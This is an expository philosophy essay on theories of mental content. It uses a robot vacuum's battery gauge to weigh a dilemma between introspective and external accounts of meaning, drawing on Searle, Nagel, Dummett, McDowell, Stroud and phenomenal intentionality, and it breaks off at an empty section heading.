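# Can an account of meaning be objective and still describe the system's own perspective?

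## Meaning, understanding and points of view

A theory of meaning, in the philosophy of mind, says what makes a state of a person, an animal or a machine be about something. A thought can be about apple blossom, and a stop sign is about what drivers must do at a junction. Philosophers call this property aboutness, or intentionality, a technical word that has nothing to do with intending. The modern discussion began in 1874, when Franz Brentano identified it as a distinctive feature of thoughts. People can think about a mountain in another country, an event millions of years away, or a person who never existed. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) calls the question of how a physical state in the head can be about such things the "content question". He admits that it has no agreed answer, even though psychology and neuroscience rely on mental content all the time.

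### A robot, its battery and its owner

A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple example. According to iRobot's *Overview of the Roomba® i Series battery and charging*, the robot drives back to its dock when it finishes a job or its battery runs low. On the dock, a ring of light on the robot pulses red while the charge is too low for cleaning, pulses white during ordinary charging and turns solid white when the battery is full. The robot must have an internal state that varies with the battery, here called the gauge, which affects both the lights and the steering. If someone cut the gauge's connection to the lights, the robot would still find its dock. If they cut its connection to the steering instead, the lights would still show the right colours, but the robot would run out of charge away from the dock.

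The reading plainly means something to the owner, but it is harder to say whether it means anything to the robot. A patent for machines of this kind, *Autonomous robot auto-docking and energy management systems and methods*, claims a robot that stops cleaning "in response to detecting a need to recharge the energy storage unit". The word "need" obscures this difficulty. If the robot misses its dock, the owner has a half-clean floor and a dead battery, but it is much less clear that anything has gone wrong for the robot.

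We might settle the matter by asking whether the reading affects what the robot does. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a test along these lines in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984). He counts anything as a representational system if its function is to indicate, by its various states, how things stand with something else. Tachometers, doorbells and nerve cells all qualify. We can ask what such a system represents (the battery) and how it represents it (as nearly empty). If the system also controls behaviour, we can ask whether either of these plays a part in the control. Dretske gives the example of a photograph of a black horse used to cover a hole in a wall. A picture of a white cow would cover the hole equally well, so what the photograph represents contributes nothing to covering it.

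The robot seems to pass, since a low reading sends it home. But a sceptic can raise the point about the photograph again. The steering circuit responds only to an electrical signal, and that signal would send the robot home whatever had produced it. However, the engineers wired the signal to the steering because it goes together with the state of the battery. So the link to the battery explains why the robot has this wiring, while the signal alone explains what the robot does on a given occasion. Theories of meaning differ on which of these explanations counts towards meaning, and the example does not settle the question.

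### The basic terms

The meaning, or content, of a state, sign or sentence is what it is about and how it presents that thing. Dretske calls these the topic and the comment. A blurred photograph of a distant black horse has the horse as its topic but presents it only as a spot.

A state has original meaning if it means something without anyone interpreting it. Derived meaning comes from being used or interpreted by beings with original meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction as examples of things with derived meaning, since people collectively agreed on what they stand for. The robot's lights also have derived meaning. Pulsing red would stand for a full battery if iRobot had decided that it should. Thoughts seem different, because a person could think about how to cross a junction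 before any convention about octagons existed.

There is also an argument from regress for taking original meaning seriously. The word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think of cats. If those thoughts were about cats only because some further interpreter took them that way, the interpreter's thoughts would need an interpreter too, and so on without end. Shea concludes that underived meaning has to come in somewhere. He allows that it might come in with sentences rather than with thoughts, though the encyclopedia's entry lists reasons against that order: thinking animals seem to have evolved before systems of communication, and infants show some fairly sophisticated mental capacities before they speak. (The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough to give a computer original meaning.)

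A system understands when it has states whose meaning is available to the system itself and guides what it does. This requires more than original meaning, and the two are easy to confuse because some definitions combine them. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defines "intrinsic intentionality" as aboutness that does not depend on outside interpretation, and adds that the state has meaning for the subject who is in it. The second part is a further requirement, because someone could hold that a state in an insect's nervous system is about the direction of the nest, regardless of what any biologist thinks, and still doubt that this meaning is available to the insect.

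A state misrepresents when it means that something is so and it is not so. Keshet denies that simple instruments can truly misrepresent. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is, in Keshet's words, "not mistaken but malfunctioning". That seems right as a description of how people talk, but the distinction still requires a standard of correctness, because a device can malfunction only if there is something it ought to be doing. Keshet and Dretske would dispute where that standard comes from. For thermometers and battery gauges, the obvious answer is the people who make and use them.

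### Why a correlation is not yet a meaning

The simplest account of what the gauge means is that low readings go together with low batteries. Correlation of this kind has an exact definition. Let R stand for "the gauge reads low" and L for "the charge is low". Then R carries information about L if R makes L more probable than it would otherwise be:

P(L | R) > P(L)

Suppose an engineer checks a robot vacuum cleaner on 1,000 occasions and finds the charge low on 100 of them. The robot's gauge, which estimates the charge from the battery's voltage, reads low on all 100 of those occasions. It also reads low on 20 others, when the battery is well charged but a freezing garage has lowered its voltage. A low reading therefore raises the probability of a low charge from 10% to about 83%, which is reliable enough for a vacuum cleaner.

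A low charge also raises the probability of a low reading, from 12% to 100%, which is the same factor of about 8.3. Each raises the probability of the other when P(L and R) is greater than P(L) × P(R), and this condition stays the same if L and R are swapped. Meaning normally has a direction that correlation lacks, since the reading is about the battery but the battery is not about the reading.

Resemblance has the same defect, which is one reason philosophers gave up "picture" theories of meaning. The encyclopedia's entry on causal theories credits a related example to Dennis Stampe, who did much to start interest in such theories in 1977. Judy and Trudy are identical twins, so a photograph of Judy resembles Trudy just as closely. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Similarly, if two robots have equally drained batteries, the gauge in one robot matches both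 batteries, but only one of them produces the reading.

Bringing in causes gives the relation a direction, but it leaves too many things at the far end. The charge affects the voltage, the voltage affects a sensor, the sensor feeds a calculation, and the calculation sets the reading. An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, goes through the steps for a laptop whose battery indicator shows "84%". The figure can mean that the screen is lit in a certain pattern, that the function which draws the text received the number 84, that the battery's own processor arrived at 84 from stored measurements of current, or that the battery really is about 84% charged. The essay arranges these from local to distal, that is, from what lies nearest the display to what lies furthest up the chain of causes. It also observes that the local readings are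 the harder ones to disrupt. Very little can come between the pattern and the screen, but a fault or a tampered input at any stage can break the connection with the charge. (Keeping the distal connection intact takes work, which the author calls reference maintenance.)

The invented robot illustrates the same point. All 120 of its low readings coincide with low voltage, but only 100 coincide with low charge. If the strongest correlation fixed the meaning, the reading would mean low voltage. Shea points out that a neural signal usually correlates best with other neural signals just before and after it, although researchers take many such signals to be about food or predators. Perception raises the same problem. When someone sees a dog, the causes of their perceptual state include both the dog and the pattern of light it casts on the retina.

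The laptop's battery figure correlates with many things besides the charge, but this does little harm. The owner wants to know how long the machine will keep running, and so takes the figure to mean the charge. The ambiguity becomes a serious problem if the aim is to say what a state means when nobody is there to choose among the things it correlates with.

The remaining problem is error. An owner would call the 20 readings in the freezing garage false alarms. But on all 120 occasions the battery was either low or very cold, and if that is what the reading means, the gauge has never been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) raises the same problem for what it calls the crude causal theory, on which a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has now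 caused the state, the state cannot mean "cat" on this theory. It has to mean something like "cat or small fox", which makes Joan right. Any other mistake would widen the meaning in the same way, so the theory leaves no room for error. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who gave this difficulty its best-known form, called it the disjunction problem.

A stricter notion of correlation does not explain error either. Dretske used a relation he called indication, in which R indicates C only if C obtains and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is exactly one. Smoke in an unspoiled forest indicates fire in this sense. If there is no fire, the smoke does not indicate one, so indication can never be mistaken. Allowing exceptions does not solve the problem, because we then cannot distinguish errors from accurate readings of something broader.

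The natural repair is to count only normal conditions, which would rule out the garage. But it would not rule out the voltage, which lies between the charge and the reading in a warm room too. It also does not explain what makes a condition normal. Dretske later suggested that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. The gauge gets its function from engineers, so its meaning is derived. Whether a function can come from anywhere else is a large and separate question.

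### Inside, outside, and three questions

A system takes the introspective standpoint when it examines its own states from within. Anyone who studies a system's behaviour, parts, history or surroundings from outside takes the external standpoint. An engineer with a voltmeter, a historian who reads the design documents and an owner who watches where the robot goes all take the external standpoint towards it. A hungry person can take the introspective standpoint towards her hunger, while her doctor takes the external one.

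To say how a gauge represents a tank, an outside observer must know more than the pointer's position. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Dretske says the observer must know what the gauge's present state is a reaction to when the gauge works properly. If the gauge goes into that state at 10 psi when it works properly, then it represents the pressure as 10 psi, whatever the pressure actually is.

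It is doubtful that the robot has an introspective standpoint. If it ran a self-test that compared the gauge with a second sensor, one part of the robot would be monitoring another, but it is not obvious that any part would be examining what the reading means. The distinction between the two standpoints is important because the central argument about them is that an account of meaning that suits one will fail for the other.

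People often confuse three separate questions: what a state means, how anyone knows what it means, and whether the system is conscious. Clay tablets in the Greek script Linear B still meant something during the centuries when nobody could read them. Shea likewise distinguishes what gives a mental state its content from how anyone can tell what that content is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories makes a comparison with water, which people recognised reliably long before anyone knew what it was. Similarly, a person may be very good at recognising her own beliefs without knowing what gives them their content.

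Shea sets consciousness aside because much of what looks like thinking goes on without it. Someone walking down a busy street keeps track of the people ahead and adjusts her step without being aware of the processing involved. If she misjudges the kerb and stumbles, explaining the stumble still requires saying how she represented the kerb. Keshet separates meaning from consciousness less sharply, and denies the thermometer a meaning of its own partly because it "does not experience or understand temperature". Keshet may be right, and Shea himself concedes that aboutness might turn out to be explicable only in terms of conscious experience. But someone would have to argue for that connection. Building it into the definition of meaning would settle the robot's case without any examination of the robot.

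### What an account of meaning has to explain

The encyclopedia's entry on teleological theories separates the question of why a state has any content at all from the question of why it has this content rather than some other. Shea thinks one theory should answer both. Either way, the answer has to be fairly definite. It should settle whether the robot's low reading concerns the charge, the voltage or the calculation, or explain why there is no fact of the matter. It also has to allow a state to keep its meaning when it is wrong, as in the freezing garage.

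Content must also help explain behavior. Shea's example is a man who misses his train because he believes that it is not yet eight o'clock. His fifteen-minute error explains why he reached the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train had left, and an account of meaning should show how a false belief can explain something so specific. Most philosophers who work on the problem add that the account must not presuppose meaning. It is true that the gauge is about the charge because the owner takes it to be, but this explanation relies on the owner's thoughts, which are also about the charge and which the account has yet to explain. Finally, if the question is what the reading means to the robot, the account must say what would make a meaning available to the robot itself, in terms that would let the engineer with the voltmeter find out whether the condition holds.

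## The dilemma, premise by premise

An engineer with a voltmeter can find out a great deal about a robot's battery gauge. It is less clear that she could find out what a reading means to the robot, and there is an argument that she could not, whatever instruments she had. It applies to people and animals as well as robots:

1. An account of what a state means rests either on the system's own standpoint or on a standpoint outside it.
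2. Other people cannot check what is available only from within a system, so an account that rests on it is not objective.
3. From outside, a state matches many things, and the observer picks the match. The account therefore gives what the state means for the observer.
4. So no account is both objective and about the system's own perspective.

This argument is a reconstruction that joins worries philosophers usually raise separately, some about consciousness and some about language. Barry Stroud, discussed below, comes closest to making the whole argument, though his version differs in an important way.

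Suppose the low reading means something to the robot that only the robot could tell. Then the engineer cannot confirm it. If she relies on her voltmeter instead, she has to choose among the things that the reading correlates with. She will probably choose the charge because the owner cares about it, which is a fact about the owner rather than the robot.

The form of the argument is valid. Premise 1 offers two options. Premise 2 rules out objectivity for one, and premise 3 rules out the system's perspective for the other, so neither option has both. But the conclusion follows only if the words keep the same sense throughout, and several of them are ambiguous.

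### "Within" the system

The phrase "rests on" in Premise 1 can mean two things. An account of a patient's hunger might rest on evidence, such as her complaints and a blood test, or on the facts that her hunger consists in. Those facts can lie entirely inside the patient even when much of the evidence comes from a laboratory. Even if the premise is only about evidence, its "either/or" is doubtful, because a doctor uses the complaints and the blood test together. A defender could answer that each half of a mixed account has its own defect. That seems too quick, since the complaints may help the doctor interpret the test, and the test may give the doctor a reason to trust or doubt the complaints.

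The word "within" causes more trouble, as a theory by the computer scientist William Rapaport shows. In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport (2003) sets out what he calls syntactic semantics, a theory of how computers can think. It starts with markers, which are symbols considered apart from anything they might stand for. Syntax is traditionally the study of how markers relate to one another, and semantics the study of how they relate to a separate domain of things that interpret them. Rapaport puts both domains into one system. When someone sees a bee, the resulting activity in her brain is her internal representative of the bee. Her concept of a bee is also brain activity, so the relation between the concept and what it applies to becomes a relation among neuron firings. On this view, the meaning of an expression for a person or a computer is its location in that system's whole network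 of expressions.

Rapaport also argues from a regress. If we understand one set of markers by relating it to another, we must already understand the other set, and so on. He concludes that some set must be understood in its own terms, by a system that is good at handling its markers. A pupil can learn to solve equations this way, by following rules for moving letters and numbers around, without ever thinking of an equation as a balance.

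He calls this a first-person perspective on cognition and considers a third-person one unnecessary for modelling it. But the theory doesn't require a system to examine its own states. If the system is a computer program, a programmer can print out the network and find the marker for bees, even if the program has no routine for inspecting the network. Outsiders can therefore observe relations inside a system. Premise 2 applies only to what the system alone can find out, by introspection or otherwise, so it gives no reason to call an account of these relations subjective.

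A location in a network may not amount to a meaning. Ginsborg (2011), in *Inside and Outside Language*, reports an argument of Stroud's against the idea that it does. Someone who learns that people use "otiose" in the same way as "functionless" learns what "otiose" means only if she understands "functionless". If she understands neither word, she has learned that the two are related but not what either means. A network of markers related only to other markers seems to contain many facts of this kind. Rapaport could reply that outside things cause some of the markers, as the bee does. But he gives the outside object very little part in what people communicate, so it is unclear how far he can rely on that reply.

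No two people have quite the same network, so Rapaport accepts that no two people ever mean exactly the same thing by a word. He quotes Bertrand Russell's example of Piccadilly, which means one thing to people who have walked along it and another to people who know it only as an important street in London. Rapaport thinks that we communicate by correcting misunderstandings until the remaining ones are small enough to ignore. If he is right, an outsider who states in her own words what a marker means to someone else will normally be slightly wrong. This is weaker than premise 3, because a slightly wrong statement can still be about the other person's meaning.

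### Objective knowledge and objective existence

Premise 2 closely resembles the argument that there cannot be a science of consciousness because science is objective and consciousness is subjective. Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, replies that this argument, which some people accept, confuses two senses of "objective".

One sense concerns knowledge. A claim is objective in this sense if people can find out whether it is true regardless of their attitudes and preferences. Searle's example is that Rembrandt was born in 1606. The claim that Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens is subjective, because no test could establish it independently of what people feel about the paintings. The other sense concerns existence. Mountains exist objectively because they do not need anyone to experience them, while a pain in Searle's lower back exists only as something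 he experiences. Yet it is a fact that he has the pain, whatever anyone's opinion. A thing can therefore exist subjectively and still be known objectively.

The same distinction applies to meaning. If what a state means to a system exists only for that system, that is a fact about how the meaning exists, and others might still be able to find out about it. Premise 2 needs the stronger claim that nobody else can have any evidence about it. If "available only from within" is defined that way, premise 2 is true but premise 1 becomes doubtful, because there is little reason to think that others can have no evidence about a system's own standpoint. Searle adds that scientists investigate electrons and the Big Bang even though nobody can observe them.

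*Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* criticises the assumption that science can account objectively only for objective properties. It argues that explanations must be objective but can explain subjective properties. The paper uses integrated information theory to try to show how this could work for the feeling that space is extended. The theory explains the structure of an experience by the causal structure of the physical system that has it. If the theory were correct, an outsider could learn about someone's experience by studying that causal structure, but the theory is highly controversial.

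Searle's distinction removes an argument that objective knowledge of subjective states is impossible, but it doesn't supply a method for getting that knowledge. Medicine faces this difficulty in practice. *Objectivity applied to embodied subjects in health care and social security medicine* adopts Searle's sense of objective knowledge and holds that descriptions of subjective phenomena can be objective in that sense. It also quotes guides from the American Medical Association that typically define an "objective finding" by test results such as X-rays and MRI scans. A scan may show that someone claiming a disability pension has a damaged disc, but the assessor still has to judge how much it hurts. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, calls it "highly idiosyncratic" to hold that normal science can accommodate things with a subjective existence alongside everything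 else. One can accept Searle's distinction and still share some of that doubt. Searle can also start from a pain he knows he has, but nobody studying a robot has an undisputed subjective state to start from.

### Objectivity as leaving a point of view

Thomas Nagel uses a more demanding notion of objectivity. Nagel (2024), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, a reissue of his 1974 essay with a new preface, counts facts as objective when beings with very different senses could understand them from many points of view. A Martian scientist who had never seen anything could understand a rainbow as a physical phenomenon, though he would miss how it looks to people. We understand rainbows better by leaving the human point of view behind. Nagel thinks the same step causes a problem for experience, because an experience is tied to a point of view, and a theory that leaves out the point of view seems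 to leave out what it was supposed to explain.

Nagel uses the bat as his example because it perceives the world mainly by sonar. A person who imagines flying around at dusk and spending the day upside down in an attic learns, at most, what it would be like for her to behave like a bat, but Nagel wants to know what it is like for the bat. People can study the bat's nervous system without a comparable obstacle, and an intelligent bat might learn more about human brains than humans ever will.

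This does not support premise 2, because Nagel denies that a point of view belongs to only one individual. He regards it as a type that many individuals can share, and says that in one sense facts about experience are "perfectly objective", since one person can know what another's experience is like. To do so, she has to be similar enough to the other to take up that point of view. A doctor who has been hungry can understand a patient's hunger without great difficulty, but she would find a bat's experience much harder to understand. On this account, other people can often check what is available from within, and their success depends on how much they have in common with the system they are studying.

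Nagel thought science could go further. At the end of the essay he proposed an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experience that would not depend on imagination or empathy, so that even beings who could not have an experience might understand something of what it was like. In his new preface, he complains that readers have taken him to place consciousness beyond scientific understanding. He wanted scientific ideas to expand beyond the kind of objectivity that suits physics. In a reply to a critic, he says that later discoveries about the experiences of bats and other animals are just the kind of result he had in mind, despite the limits that biological differences impose. So even Nagel rejects the strongest form of the conclusion. He expects an objective account of another creature's perspective to be incomplete but possible.

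It is also unclear how much of this applies to meaning. Nagel says that an analysis in terms of intentional states cannot capture experience, because we could ascribe such states to robots that behaved like people and experienced nothing. This suggests he thinks a system can have states that are about things without having any experience. The bat example gives this idea some support. We cannot imagine what the bat's sonar is like, but we can already say that it lets the bat discriminate distance, size, shape, motion and texture. It may be much easier to discover what the bat's states are about than how they feel. To use Nagel's argument against accounts of meaning, someone would have to show that a state means something to a system only through what it is like for that system to be in it.

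### Who picks the match

Premise 3 combines two claims. The first, that a state matches many things, is hard to dispute, since the gauge's reading varies with both the charge and the voltage. The second, that the observer's choice settles what the reading means, does not follow from the first. A doctor may choose among a dozen illnesses that fit a patient's cough, but her choice is a hypothesis that can be wrong, and it does not determine which illness the patient has.

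An observer's choice would create the meaning only if nothing about the system favoured one match over the others. According to some theories, something does, such as what evolution selected the state for or what the system needs to persist. Other philosophers argue that nothing does, or that one can read almost any meaning into a physical system. Premise 3 therefore depends on a substantial dispute and cannot serve as a starting point. The premise looks correct for the vacuum cleaner's gauge, since the engineers' and owner's purposes select the charge, but an artefact may not be typical.

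"Meaning for the observer" is also ambiguous. Suppose certain birds cry out when a hawk approaches, and a zoologist says the cry means there is a hawk nearby. She has stated the meaning using her own concept of a hawk, which the birds may not have. If they give the same cry at any large bird, her statement is inaccurate. But the cry could have meant something to the other birds before there were any zoologists. An account can use an observer's concepts without making the meaning depend on the observer. The same distinction is central to a long debate about language, in which some participants come close to accepting the dilemma's conclusion.

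### Dummett, McDowell and Stroud

This debate is about whole languages, so "outside" here means outside language or meaning, whereas in the dilemma it meant outside a particular system. The debate began when Donald Davidson proposed that a theory of meaning for a language could take the form of a theory of truth, which gives the conditions under which each sentence is true. For Spanish, the theory would include the statement that "es una cama" is true of an object if and only if the object is a bed. An English speaker could learn some Spanish from that. The corresponding theory of English, written in English, states that "is a bed" is true of an object if and only if the object is a bed, and nobody could learn from this what a bed is.

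Davidson expected this result, but Michael Dummett thought it showed that something was missing. *Should We Be Modest?* (Özaltun 2022) quotes the terms Dummett introduced for the problem. A modest theory of meaning interprets a language for someone who already has the concepts it expresses. A full-blooded theory explains the concepts themselves, at least those behind the language's basic terms. Dummett held that a satisfactory theory had to be full-blooded, because it should explain what speakers understand when they understand their language. Someone could know from its form alone that the sentence "'Moses' denotes Moses" is true, without knowing who Moses was, so knowing that it is true is not enough to understand the name.

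Dummett also objects that a modest theory, by pairing words with concepts, treats language as a code, as if people first had thoughts and then put them into words. He considers a child who can tell squares from other shapes before she can talk. Even if we say that she already has the concept of a square and only has to attach the word to it, we still have to explain what it is to attach a word to a concept. Her earlier ability to sort shapes does not explain that.

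McDowell (1987), in *In defence of modesty*, took the other side. According to Ginsborg, he replied that any theory has to use some concepts, and a theory of a whole language will need some of the concepts that the language expresses, so it cannot convey all of them to a reader who has none. McDowell also offered a better statement of Dummett's aim. A theory can be "as from outside" if it uses a word such as "square" for things in the world and never inside a clause that gives what somebody thinks or means. This allows "she applies the word 'square' to square things" but rules out "she means by it that the thing is square". Dummett accepted the correction.

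McDowell still doubted that a theory could both pass the test and be about meaning. In *Use and Meaning*, Heck describes the challenge as finding a notion of use that is not behaviouristic and does not already have meaning built into it. If we describe a speaker as making noises in certain circumstances, we seem to leave out what she is saying, but if we describe her as telling someone that the box is square, our description already includes the meaning. McDowell concluded that only modest theories are available. Özaltun similarly concludes that no single description of our linguistic abilities can both present speech as a rational activity and give Dummett the full-blooded theory he wanted.

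Stroud (1998), in *The Theory of Meaning and the Practice of Communication*, objects to a different part of Dummett's demand. Dummett wanted a speaker's knowledge of her language to "guide, prompt, or control" what she says. Stroud points out that knowledge can guide only someone who understands it. Instructions in English can guide a person learning Spanish, but a child learning her first language could not understand any instructions without already having the concepts used to state them. He makes the same objection to theories that explain a sentence's meaning by the conditions that would justify uttering it. If a person knew only that she would now be justified in producing certain sounds, she would not know what she was asserting by producing them.

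Stroud explains his wider position, which Ginsborg examines in detail, with an example from Wittgenstein. A builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings one. If we describe this from outside, as only sounds and movements, Stroud thinks we have not said that anyone gave an order, and the sounds remain "dead". If we describe it from inside and say that the builder ordered a slab, our description is correct, but it uses the notion of meaning that we hoped to explain.

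This resembles the dilemma, but for Stroud "inside" means engaged with some community's understanding of its words. Another builder can tell whether the assistant understood by watching what he brings, without looking into his mind. The inside account is therefore objective in Searle's sense, but its weakness is that it does not explain meaning in general. Since Stroud's argument does not need premise 2, anyone who escapes the dilemma by rejecting that premise still has to answer Stroud.

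Ginsborg replies that Stroud conflates two claims. The first, which she accepts, is that we cannot describe the builders properly without using our own concept of a slab. The second is that we cannot describe them properly without using concepts such as meaning, ordering or saying. She argues that the second does not follow from the first, because the description "when he hears a shout of 'Slab' he brings a slab" uses the concept of a slab but no concept of meaning. No theory could teach the builders' language to someone with no concepts at all, but that was never a reasonable demand. It may still be possible to explain, without mentioning meaning, how sounds come to have it.

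That does seem to undermine Stroud's argument as Ginsborg presents it. It does not show that such an explanation will succeed, and Ginsborg thinks that regular behaviour is not enough. She imagines two automata, one programmed to make the sound "Slab" where a slab is needed and the other to bring one. They would display the same regularity as the builders, but Stroud takes meaningful language to involve more than this. Ginsborg's own proposal explains meaning from outside meaning, but not from outside "all consciousness of normativity", roughly a speaker's sense that a response is right or wrong. It is only partly reductive, since it leaves this sense unexplained. We would still need to know what it is for a builder or a machine to treat its own response as correct, and how an outsider could tell.

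### What would be lost

If McDowell and Stroud are right, we can still learn most of what people ordinarily want to know about meaning. We can write dictionaries and translate books. Linguists can show how a limited stock of words and rules produces an unlimited number of sentences. We can also still give everyday explanations. Stroud imagines travelling in Turkey with a friend who is having a much better time than he is because the friend knows Turkish.

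We would lose a general explanation of how there can be meaning at all. Ginsborg quotes Stroud acknowledging that facts about meaning, as he understands them, do not seem able to explain this. We might also lose a less ambitious explanation, one that removes the mystery of how a child who understands no words comes to understand some.

We can perhaps live without these explanations for other people, since we already share their languages or can learn them. We cannot join a bat's practices in the same way, and it is unclear whether a robot vacuum cleaner has any practices to join. If an account has to be given from inside a shared understanding, we cannot use it to recognise understanding that we do not share. So the loss is greatest for animals and machines, where it is hardest to find out by other means what a state means to the system.

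Gauker (2026) would not regard this as much of a loss. He holds that we don't need to analyze the concept of meaning. At most, we need to explain what people do when they talk about meaning, and he thinks they are disciplining their own language. For example, a builder whose apprentice keeps bringing beams when asked for slabs might correct him by telling him what "slab" means. This kind of talk depends on a more basic practice of using language to get things done, which Gauker thinks philosophers should explain instead. His proposal may be attractive for human speech, but it is less helpful for a bat, which has states that seem to be about its surroundings but doesn't talk about what they mean.

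### Ways out

The replies to the dilemma differ in which step they reject:

- **Premise 1 (one standpoint or the other).** An account can combine a system's own reports with outside evidence. It can also describe facts that are internal to the system and that outsiders can inspect, as Rapaport's theory does. This is enough to break the "either/or", although such an account must still show that the facts it describes amount to meaning.
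- **Premise 2 (no checking from outside).** Searle's distinction shows that a subjective fact can be something people know objectively, and Nagel thinks that similar creatures can often know each other's experiences. As a general claim, the premise fails. It could still hold for a particular system if nobody had any good evidence about what its states mean to it.
- **Premise 3 (the observer picks).** Theories based on functions, or on what a system needs in order to persist, claim that facts about the system select the match. This reply requires an actual theory that picks out the right match, so pointing out the ambiguity in the premise is not enough.
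- **The importance of the conclusion.** An interpretivist can accept that meaning depends on how an observer could interpret a system, and deny that there is any further meaning to find. Stroud accepts that meaning has no general explanation from outside and tries to show that we should not have expected one. Gauker gives up the search for an analysis of meaning altogether.

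## What introspection can and cannot settle

People who hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" usually take it to be about either relatives who visit or going to visit relatives. Each hearer can tell which way she took it without asking anyone. Cases like this make introspection look like a good place to start an account of meaning, even if other people have trouble checking the results.

According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, at least some meaning comes from the "phenomenal" character of experience. This is what an experience is like for whoever has it, such as the taste of coffee or the feel of a toothache. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions. In the weak version, some mental states mean what they do because of what it is like to be in them. The moderate version, which most defenders hold, adds that all other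 mental states get their meaning at least partly from these. The strong version denies that other mental states have any meaning. On the moderate and strong versions, original meaning comes only from conscious experience.

### The case for starting with experience

Horgan and Tienson (2002) defend the theory with a thought experiment. A woman sees a picture hanging crooked on a wall. Somewhere else is a being whose experiences have always been exactly like hers. It might be a brain in a vat, which a computer stimulates just as her senses stimulate her brain. This brain also seems to see a crooked picture. Her experience is accurate and the brain's is not, but each is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of the viewer. So experience alone seems to determine what would have to be true for it to be accurate.

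The brain also accepts what it seems to see, and it can seem to the brain that it is checking the picture with a spirit level. Horgan and Tienson conclude that it has the same belief as the woman. They extend the argument to thoughts about things out of sight, such as the thought that there is beer in the fridge, and eventually to scientific theories, since it also seems to the brain that it reads and runs experiments. If they are right, no theory that bases all meaning on causes outside the head can be correct. Their account also allows for error, which the crude causal theory could not. The brain's beliefs keep their meaning even though nearly everything it believes about its surroundings is false.

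The philosopher Uriah Kriegel adds that people can think about Bigfoot, even though nobody can stand in a relation to something that doesn't exist. He infers that thinking about something is a property of the thinker alone rather than a relation to the thing, and he suggests that this property is a kind of experience.

Another argument, which the philosopher Angela Mendelovici has developed at length, concerns theories on which a state means whatever it tracks in the world. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* explains that, on such a theory, the red in someone's experience of a tomato might be a reflectance property, roughly the tomato's tendency to reflect some wavelengths of light more than others. But the red she seems to see is a simple quality, with nothing about wavelengths in it. The theory therefore assigns her experience a content that does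 not match what she takes herself to see.

A defender of tracking theories can answer that people think about water without thinking of it as H₂O. Likewise, introspection may show how the tomato's colour looks without showing what the colour is. The mismatch argument is also awkward because, if experience attributes a simple quality to tomatoes and tomatoes have only reflectances, every ordinary experience of colour is mistaken. Mendelovici accepts that result, but others may prefer to distrust introspection here.

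Woodward thinks such mismatches are symptoms of a deeper problem, which is that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another. Mendelovici and David Bourget say in a 2023 paper that naturalistic theories have made little progress on this problem. Piccinini (2023) disputes that in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*. Nobody has shown why a causal chain from a battery to a gauge should give the gauge a meaning of its own, but it is also unclear why an experience should be about anything. Defenders of the phenomenal theory say that nobody can conceive of a person having a reddish experience without representing red. That may be true for colours, but a similar claim about thoughts of the square root function is much less obvious.

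### Thoughts that feel like nothing

The theory works only if thinking has a feel of its own. Horgan and Tienson believe it does, because thinking that rabbits have tails feels different to them from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets, even though the same animals would make both thoughts true. Defenders also compare experiences that involve the same sounds. Two people listening to the news in French have very different experiences if only one of them knows the language. Kriegel imagines two languages in which the same sounds report a distant war in one and tell a bedtime story in the other.

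These cases show that understanding makes a difference to experience, but the difference might come from the accompanying pictures and emotions rather than from the thought itself. A war and a bedtime story, for example, bring different pictures to mind. Mendelovici tries to rule this out with the case of someone who mistakenly uses "megagon", the word for a million-sided figure, for a thousand-sided one. This person may have the same words and images in mind as someone who uses the word correctly, since both figures look like circles. Any remaining difference in feel would have to come from the thoughts. But the two experiences belong to different people, so nobody can compare them.

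The philosopher Robert Wilson tried the opposite test on himself. He had the thought that George Bush was President of the United States, and noticed images and sounds from one of Bush's speeches. He took a break, doodled a little, had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive. Those who hold that feel determines content can reply that several feels might fix the same content. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object more generally that if feel determines content, the two must vary together in the right way, and that Horgan and Tienson have not established this even for beliefs based on perception. There is no agreed way to decide between conflicting introspective reports, which is the practical difficulty behind premise 2.

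The main objection is that a great deal of mental life has no feel at all. Most people believed five minutes ago that monkeys like bananas, although they were not thinking about monkeys. Psychologists also describe unconscious states that represent the grammar of a sentence or guide a hand towards a cup. Defenders of the phenomenal theory have three ways of dealing with such states:

- **Deny that they have meaning.** Mendelovici takes this view of unexpressed beliefs, and allows that people may usefully treat unconscious states as if they represented something.
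- **Claim that they have a feel.** Some theorists suggest that a person can have experiences she is not aware of, at least in the case of certain unconscious processes.
- **Derive their meaning from conscious states.** Searle treats an unexpressed belief as a disposition to have a conscious thought. Kriegel says that an unconscious state means whatever an ideally rational interpreter, who knows all the other facts, would take it to mean.

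All of these have drawbacks. If we deny the meaning, we give up much of what psychology seems to explain. If there can be experiences that nobody notices, introspection is a poor guide to experience. Searle's view has trouble with a man who sincerely thinks that women are men's equals but keeps treating them as inferior, since his behaviour suggests a belief that is absent from his conscious thoughts. Kriegel's interpreter is an imaginary observer, so his theory still explains much of the mind from outside.

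None of this refutes the weak version, and Horgan and Tienson's example of the crooked picture supports it. It seems fair to accept that perceptual experience has some content of its own, but to doubt that how thinking feels determines everything a person thinks.

### Plus and quus

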